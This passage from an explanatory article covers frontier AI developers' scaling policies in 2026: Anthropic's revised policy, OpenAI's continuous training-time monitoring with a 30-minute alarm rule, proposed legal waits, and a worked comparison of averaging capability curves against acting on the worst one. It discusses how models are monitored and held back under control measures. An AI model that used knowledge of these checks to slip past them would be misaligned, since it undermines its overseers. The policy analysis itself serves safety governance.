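In *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, considered the first Anthropic and OpenAI policies worthwhile but underspecified and not conservative enough. Anthropic then made its own rule less specific by dropping the sixfold buffer in its October 2024 revision, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The revision also doubled the time limit, because testing every three months had left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. The two-curve example supports the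 reason for dropping the buffer, but uncertainty about the right size could equally justify a larger buffer.

### The rules in 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. Instead of a compute interval, the July version requires a public report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The new policy firmly commits Anthropic to delay only in certain competitive situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy also allows for pauses in other cases.

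With a calendar rule, the steps grow when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute increases ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when the rate of progress doubles. At the normal rate, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 3 in six months. At the doubled rate, those factors become 3 and 9, so the six-month step would be larger than any of the compute intervals in the table.

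Anthropic may already have reached its threshold for such an acceleration. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a news brief on the Swedish site Techkoll, relays a claim that by 10 November the wording in the company's stock-market filing had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" this threshold. This evidence is second-hand, and models that could replace the company's researchers can also meet the threshold.

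The other two companies have also moved away from fixed multiples of compute. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework relies on regular tests with alert levels set below the danger level. In 2026, OpenAI added continuous monitoring of its strongest models during training and evaluation with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring could catch dangerous behaviour between scheduled tests, but it does not limit how much more capable the next model is.

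Anthropic's chief executive has since called for legal speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop the next one, except for safety work. He also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, but gives no values for them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own wait of 14 days. A wait gives evaluators time to test the current model, which matters if they need 150 good tasks, but it does not by itself make the next step smaller.

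### Averaging the curves or acting on the worst one

A developer who knows about both curves in the example still has to decide how to use them. The developer could average their predictions, as in Bayesian model averaging, or act on the most pessimistic curve that is still credible.

Suppose the developer gives the bent curve a weight of 10%. The results so far cannot change this weight, because both curves fit them equally well. At 10,000 times the base compute, the averaged prediction is

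0.9 × 14.3% + 0.1 × 57.1% = 18.6%.

The average is below the 20% threshold, so a developer who relied on it would make the hundredfold jump. The prediction that should have caused alarm raised the average by only about four percentage points. A developer who acted on the bent curve would stop before reaching 1,570 times the base.

Averaging does much better with a smaller step. At 1,000 times the base, neither curve predicts a dangerous success rate, so both rules allow a tenfold step. If the system then completes 21 of 150 tasks, that result is about 31 times as likely under the bent curve as under the steady one. The bent curve's weight rises from 10% to 78%, and the averaged prediction for 10,000 times the base rises to 48%. If the system completes only 12, the bent curve's weight falls below 1%. Averaging works best when the developer can recover from a mistake and the next test can distinguish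 the curves. In Yin and Yuan's simulated trials, which came close to those conditions, averaging never did as badly as the worst single skeleton.

Acting on the worst curve makes more sense when one mistake could be irreversible. The developer then can't count on later results to correct the weights, and one pessimistic curve may be the only warning. Acting on the worst curve also doesn't require precise weights, which helps when there is no data to set them.

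Its weakness is that someone can always propose a worse curve. A curve whose slope rises thirtyfold just above 100 times the base also fits the three results, and it predicts a success rate above 99% after a fourfold step. If that curve counts as credible, the developer cannot take even that step. The existing results don't rule that curve out, so the developer has to decide how sharp a bend is credible, and that decision plays the same role as a prior.

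People disagree about whether the drawbacks of stopping count against the rule. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because of the benefits he expects. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the US congressman Greg Casar argues for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. For someone who shares his view, a rule that stops progress short of that point is working as intended. Slower progress can also allow more safety work, since *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a company cannot use the compute it spends on safety to serve customers or advance its models.

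A developer can also average the harm instead of the success rate. The averaged prediction of 18.6% does not show the 10% chance that the jump to 10,000 times the base would cross the threshold. If the harm from crossing it would be more than ten times the benefit of the jump, the expected harm exceeds the benefit and the developer should not jump. If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, a weight of just over 0.1% on the bent curve is enough to rule the jump out. The developer cannot tell from tests below the bend whether the right weight is 0.1% or 10%.
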